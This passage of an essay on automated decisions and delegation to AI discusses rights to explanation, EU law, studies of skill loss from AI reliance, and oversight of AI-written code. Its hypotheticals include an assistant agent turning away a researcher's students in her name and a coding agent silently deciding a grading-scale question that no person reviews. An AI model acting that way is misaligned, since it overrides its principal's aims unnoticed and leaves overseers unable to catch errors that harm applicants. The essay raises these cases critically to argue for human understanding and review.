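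April's grades show how the last of these could be true. An audit that found the fault and re-ranked everyone with a German diploma would do more good than an explanation that left each of them to notice it, and the audit would also help people who never complain. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

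Vredenburgh's best reply is that explanations do some things audits don't. April can't learn from an audit how to prepare for her next application, and auditors often need a complaint to know where to look. The argument from rarity is also weaker than it seems. Most criminal convictions may well be correct, but people still need a right of appeal because nobody knows beforehand which ones are wrong. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that a company would correct more mistakes by spending the money on audits. That may be true of some institutions and not others, and finding out would take evidence about costs and errors.

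They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in policy. This objection counts against laws that apply only to automated decisions, but not against Vredenburgh or Jongepier and Keymolen, whose arguments also cover human decisions.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, asks what a right to explanation would entitle people to. "An opaque system made this decision" is an explanation of sorts, but it would satisfy hardly anyone. A useful explanation has to identify what made a difference to the decision, in a form that helps people judge its fairness, protect their autonomy or assess wider social harm. Taylor argues that people often need to know the reasons for a decision to do these things, and that such reasons may be impossible to extract from an automated system. Taylor recommends evaluating the system's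 outcomes instead.

The company's reasons for counting career gaps don't have to come from the network, though, because the people who chose to use the system can state them. This reply works if they know which factors the system counts. If the network has found a pattern that nobody has noticed, the company can't defend using it, and Taylor's doubts are justified.

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifiable AI, in the sense Savulescu defended with Babic and Cohen, is better than transparent AI at helping people avoid bad outcomes and challenge decisions. Vredenburgh's view is similar in that her normative explanations are also justifications, but she insists that the people affected should hear them.

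Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, object to opaque systems for a different reason. They say that decision-makers owe people proper *consideration*, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. If they are right, April could have a complaint even if she never wanted to reapply or appeal. An explanation might show her that nobody had considered her application properly, but it would not make up for that failure.

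### Whether the cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, while an accurate one may be too complicated for most people to use. Vredenburgh also notes that tailoring an explanation to each person would be very expensive and would require the company to collect a lot of private information.

Vredenburgh would give people a high-level description of the rules and free access to expert advisers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An adviser can also compare cases. One applicant with a German diploma can hardly tell why she ranked tenth, but an adviser who hears from fifteen such applicants may see the pattern. Vredenburgh thinks this is affordable because advisers mainly need to know how an institution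 works. She would let AI systems do some of the explaining when the stakes are lower.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge the premise about cost in another way. They argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it tracks the truth and people can check it independently. But in many decisions the criteria have to be discovered along the way. They say that reliable and checkable explanations then conflict with accuracy, whether the decision-maker is a person or an AI system. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right.

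A driving examiner can list in advance what a learner must do to pass, but a company may discover what makes a good researcher only as it compares applicants. Suppose a short, checkable rule would judge 90% of applicants correctly and a neural network judges 96% correctly. Switching from the network to the rule would mean 60 more mistakes for every 1,000 applicants, and the people the rule misjudged would have a complaint too.

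Vredenburgh would let the company decide with the complicated system and explain its decisions with a simpler rule. This preserves the accuracy of the decisions but makes the explanations less reliable, since some applicants will prepare for a rule that does not describe how the system treats them. She accepts this when an institution distributes benefits. But when it distributes serious harms or entitlements, she thinks the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply, even if those procedures are more accurate.

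The two sides therefore disagree little about April. Vredenburgh doesn't demand a full explanation of every hiring decision, and Cordasco and Véliz allow that a company may owe a detailed one for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. The weakest part of Vredenburgh's case is her claim that explanations of algorithms are "possible and cheap". A tool like LIME can produce an explanation easily, but that explanation can be wrong about the effect of the change an applicant plans to make.

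### What citizens can demand

A company could explain perfectly to April why she was rejected without anyone asking whether employers should use such systems at all. Strandburg (2019) observed in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the debate had focused on explaining decisions to the people subject to them, and that some scholars thought this focus neglected accountability to the public.

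In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher warned of "the threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the process and understand it. Systems too complicated for this could make government less legitimate even if they improved its decisions. He doubted that either resisting such systems or finding better ways to work with them would fully solve the problem.

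Seth Lazar proposes a *publicity requirement*. As Taylor summarises it, automated decision-making intensifies existing relations of power, so those who authorise that power must be able to tell whether officials are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar thinks this requires explanations. To check this, a citizen needs to know what the rules are, who authorised them and whether officials follow them, but the reasons behind April's rank would be of little use to her.

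Pamuk agrees that the public needs explanations but argues that the usual kinds create new forms of dependence. Counterfactual explanations make people depend on the state and its system. She imagines a child protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving house or getting treatment for a mental illness. Correct advice would make the parents better able to keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over their lives, because they could hardly refuse to follow it and would have no way to question it.

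Transparency makes people depend on experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment, publishing much of its data and inviting outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool discriminates, and most of the affected families cannot settle the question themselves.

Pamuk therefore wants officials to give a *system-level justification*, in which they defend the system's purpose, the quantity they chose to optimise, how well they trained the system to optimise it, and its effects on different groups. One of her examples is the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, which uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. A student given a counterfactual might learn which phrases led the department to revoke her visa,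 and other students would then avoid those phrases. For a system-level justification, the department would have to explain how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used for training, and how many wrongly revoked visas it would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

Pamuk's best evidence comes from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to predict grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. The government said it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Citizens judged the algorithm unfair, although by Pamuk's account it met Lazar's procedural standards, since the minister had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate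 on any legally protected ground.

The case supports Pamuk's claim that a lawful system can still need a political defence. It is less clear that people's power came from the government's justification. Students already knew what grades they expected, and many were disappointed on the same day, so they might have protested without it. An applicant like April usually doesn't know how others fared, so a public account of the system's effects could make more difference to her. But Pamuk's proposal is about governments. A private employer doesn't act in the name of its applicants, and would probably justify itself to the public only if a law required it to.

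### What European law provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. April needs this right if the software lost her degree or garbled her grades. For certain automated decisions, Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The second right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Having the hiring manager make the final decision is meant to protect April, but it may put her outside this right and so weaken her claim to an explanation. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, April has a good argument if the manager approves nearly every ranking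 he sees, and a much weaker one if he weighs each application.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

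The ruling aims to help people understand why a decision was made, at least well enough to check and contest it. It would help April find out that the system had misread her grades. But it requires the company to disclose the principles it applied, not to justify them.

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a decision is not fully automated. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in an area such as hiring, and the decision must significantly affect someone in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. April could learn how much the ranking counted and what else the manager considered. This would help her understand how the manager used the system to reach the decision, but not necessarily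 how the system works. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as were the oversight duties for hiring systems, which have been postponed to December 2027. The article is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so a company could dispute whether an applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

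People can't ask about a system they have never heard of. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* therefore also lists the duties in Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR and Article 26 of the AI Act to tell people about automated decisions. These rules probably do little for the students the Secretary Agent turned away, because being refused a meeting rarely affects someone as seriously as the law requires.

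If April wants the company to defend the half-point deduction itself, discrimination law may serve her better than either right to an explanation. When a rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, EU law requires an employer to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The company would then have to say why a career gap should count against anyone, and a court could reject its answer.

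## The agency of people who delegate work and judgement to AI

Unlike April, who never agreed to let a machine rank her, the research leader chose her Secretary Agent. Suppose it saves her two hours a day, which she spends on research. This seems to give her more agency, which is the capacity to form aims, judge, and act on one's own reasons. But the agent has also been turning away her students in her name. Delegation extends her agency as long as the results still depend on what she cares about and she can notice and correct them when they don't. Otherwise it reduces her agency, however much time it saves.

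### The tool, the product and the reasons

Someone who delegates may not understand the tool, what it produces, or her own reasons for accepting the result. A calculator, a tax adviser and an AI agent compare roughly as follows.

| | Calculator | Tax adviser | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Few users know how it multiplies | The client can't follow all his thinking but knows what advisers are trained to do | Even its developers can't fully explain it, and it may fail at a task close to one it does well |
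| The product | A number that the user can roughly check | A tax return that the client can partly follow and ask about | Perhaps a week of replies or thousands of lines of code, more than the user will read |
| Reasons for accepting it | A long record of correct answers to the same kind of sum | His qualifications, and his liability for mistakes | Often a few good results on other tasks |

Few people mind not understanding how a calculator works, because they choose the calculation, it has one right answer, and they would notice if 40 × 50 came out as 200. A tax adviser makes choices for a client, but can ask the client first. When the Secretary Agent turns down a student to keep a slot free for a journalist, it weighs one of the research leader's aims against another. If she never looks at the week's replies, she doesn't know which aims she has been pursuing through the agent.

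When people delegate work to an AI system, not knowing how it works is usually the least important gap in their knowledge. A mathematician who can check every line of a proof loses little by not knowing how an AI system found it. Someone who can't judge the result may still have good reasons to accept it, such as the system's test record on similar cases. Delegation becomes a problem when a person can't judge the result and has no good reason to accept it.

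People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson gave 1,445 crowd-workers simple image-classification tasks, and many followed wrong recommendations from an AI system. The researchers suggest that some of them felt pressure to conform because algorithms have a kind of official standing at work. A worker who gives in to this pressure may tell herself that she trusts the system's accuracy. In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

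### The argument for loss

The philosopher Dina Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone who has to decide whether to adopt an animal she can't see. A system with a reported high success rate tells her how likely it is to be a dog. This is the wolf classifier again, and she doesn't know that it relies on snow. Babushkina holds that a responsible decision-maker has to evaluate her reasons, and that people who hand over parts of their thinking risk losing the abilities they need to do so. The worry can be set out as an argument:

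1. People act on reasons of their own only if they can judge the advice and results that they adopt.
2. Relying heavily on AI for a kind of judgement weakens people's ability to make it.
3. So people who rely heavily on AI may go on approving things that they can no longer judge.
4. Such people are in charge only in name.

One reply is that everybody depends on experts, so the first premise can't require people to work everything out for themselves. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice acts on her own reasons if she has good grounds for trusting him and knows what she wants from the operation. This seems right, and it means that people can delegate a great deal and still act on their own reasons. But the person adopting the animal fails this weaker test too, because she never asked which photographs the success rate came from. Babushkina adds that such a person is still free and able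 to find out, so she may be to blame for letting her judgement decay.

Delegation also frees attention. If the research leader forgets how to manage a calendar but reads her students' drafts more carefully, she has probably gained. However, the abilities people lose by delegating sometimes support ones they want to keep. For example, she may have noticed that a student was struggling partly because she read his emails herself.

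A third reply is that a group can understand something that no single member understands. *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, a proposal from November 2026, sets a sensible standard. The members must understand different parts, be able to find and combine each other's expertise, examine their disagreements, and renew the group's understanding when people leave. A vendor could meet this standard even if no engineer understands the whole hiring system. Documentation that nobody reads would not be enough, and the vendor would also fall short if every engineer relied on the same AI system to understand their part.

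### What reliance does to skill

Several recent experiments bear on the second premise, which is a factual claim. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one of them, 585 people took a short test on fractions and then worked through 11 problems. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 that would give answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

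An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the first problems, and the assistant helped weak participants solve enough to stay in.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. Those who said they mostly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Both groups had done about equally well on the first test, but they chose how to use the assistant, so something else about them may explain the difference. The session took only about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for trying harder. The results are better evidence that people missed some practice and lost some patience than that they lost a skill they already had.

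*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar code library, while completing two tasks. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, these programmers scored 4.15 points lower than the others. (The paper puts the gap at 17%, although 4.15 ÷ 27 is about 15%.) They also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was in finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

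Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions. Four people who let the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions about the code, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove anything, but the results suggest that people can have an assistant write code and still come to understand it.

INSEAD Knowledge describes a longer study with a similar result, a 12-week experiment in which a chess platform gave all students AI tips at key moments. Students who could also ask for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while the rest improved by 64%. The first group knew they relied on the help too much, but their use of it kept increasing. Timing may matter too. Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* reports a small study in which people thought more critically if they worked on the problem themselves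 before turning to a chatbot.

Unaided performance matters much less if the assistant is always available and always right, but a person whose job is to check the AI's work needs some ability that does not come from the AI. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a 2026 article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, he writes that direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and that people who had come to rely on the system then missed even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

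Experience does not necessarily protect people from relying too much on AI. In the experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters judged applicants less accurately with a better AI system, and this result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. They presumably still knew how to judge a résumé but had stopped making the effort. The second premise therefore covers two problems, since novices may never learn to judge and experts may stop using the ability they have. More training would help the novices, but the experts may need a reason to assess the work themselves.

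### Twice as many changes to review

Programmers have gone further than most people in handing work to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting). The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

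Some of that increase may have had other causes. When He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The company also gave them unlimited access to the tools, so other companies may gain less.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

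The shares understate the growth in changes with no human reviewer and exaggerate the decline in written human comments. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, even though their share fell. People were doing more reviewing in total, but AI-assisted output grew faster.

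He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were not unusually common after AI-written changes. These measures can miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also doesn't measure understanding. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line, and the developer who submitted it may know it thoroughly or may never have looked at it.

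### A program nobody has read

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people produced with AI received no explicit review. Suppose an engineer at the vendor of April's hiring system asks a coding agent to convert foreign grades to a common scale. The agent writes 2,000 lines, another AI system approves them, and no person reads them. The program reverses the German grading scale, so it misreads April's diploma.

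April may still demand an answer from the vendor, and "the AI wrote it" is no better an excuse than blaming the computer. But the engineer might not be able to give her a good answer.

She could point out that programmers have long released instructions that hardly anyone reads, because a *compiler* translates their code into instructions for the machine. But a compiler follows fixed rules, so the programmer's own code determines what the program does. The engineer's request did not specify which end of the German scale was best, so the agent decided, and no person knew there was a decision to make.

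Somebody therefore needs to know which choices in the program affect people. The engineer could read all 2,000 lines to find out, but a tired reader could easily miss the mistake. The engineer could also have the agent list its assumptions, and test the program on real diplomas from ten countries. Someone who knows those countries' grades should supply the expected results, because if the agent supplied them, its tests would probably contain the same mistake as its program.

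*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) describes a similar danger in spreadsheets. AI may reduce small slips such as typing errors but introduce systematic ones. It can also leave the nominal author with a spreadsheet she has never understood, whereas a person who writes a program by hand probably understood it once, even if she later forgets how it works.

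So someone can answer for a program that no person has read if she knows what it is for, which choices it makes about people, how independent tests checked those choices, and where nobody has tested the program. She must also be able to stop it and get it fixed. An engineer who knows only that the tests passed can accept the blame, but she can't explain much to April.

### Stating who must understand what

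*Understanding-First AI Engineering* recommends writing such conditions down from the start, so they can influence the design. An *understanding requirement* states who must understand what, for what purpose and how deeply. It also states what help they may use, how someone will check their understanding, how much time and money this may take, and when to repeat the check. For the hiring system, part of the result might look like this:

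| Who | What they must understand | How deeply | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's engineer | The grade converter | Well enough to predict its result for a new country and repair a fault | Plant a fault and ask her to find it with the logs but without the coding agent |
| The hiring manager | Where the rankings are unreliable | Well enough to pick out the applicants he should judge himself | Give him a batch that includes unusual applicants |
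| The company's director | Why the company counts career gaps | Well enough to defend or change the policy | Have someone who opposes the policy question her |

The company could repeat these checks whenever the system changes, someone new takes over or the company starts recruiting in another country. A new team should have to find the right expertise, apply it and say what it still doesn't know, because a team can receive the documents without understanding them.

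The checks need not delay all the work. An AI system could repair a fault at once, and an engineer could reconstruct the fault afterwards in a separate copy. But if a person has to make a decision that depends on understanding the fault, they must study it first. Busy companies may postpone this learning indefinitely, so the proposal calls for someone to be responsible for it and for clear criteria for completing it.

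People need to understand an AI system's behaviour to catch its errors, but even if it never makes a mistake, they also need that understanding to work out what they want, make decisions together, and satisfy their curiosity. For example, the research leader could compare two simulated weeks, one protecting time for students and the other for funders. She might discover that she cares about her students more than her instructions suggest. The agent would keep following the old instructions until she approved new ones.

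The proposal illustrates its approach with hypothetical cases and does not measure whether the approach improves anyone's understanding. People could rehearse for the checks, and an employer could use the records to monitor staff. The proposal also allows people to delegate without understanding, which is sensible for tasks such as writing a script to rename holiday photographs.

A company that required a person to understand every AI-written change would have to slow the AI down or hire many more reviewers. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer look at. For example, a new colour for a button could go through unread, but a program that converts applicants' grades should not.
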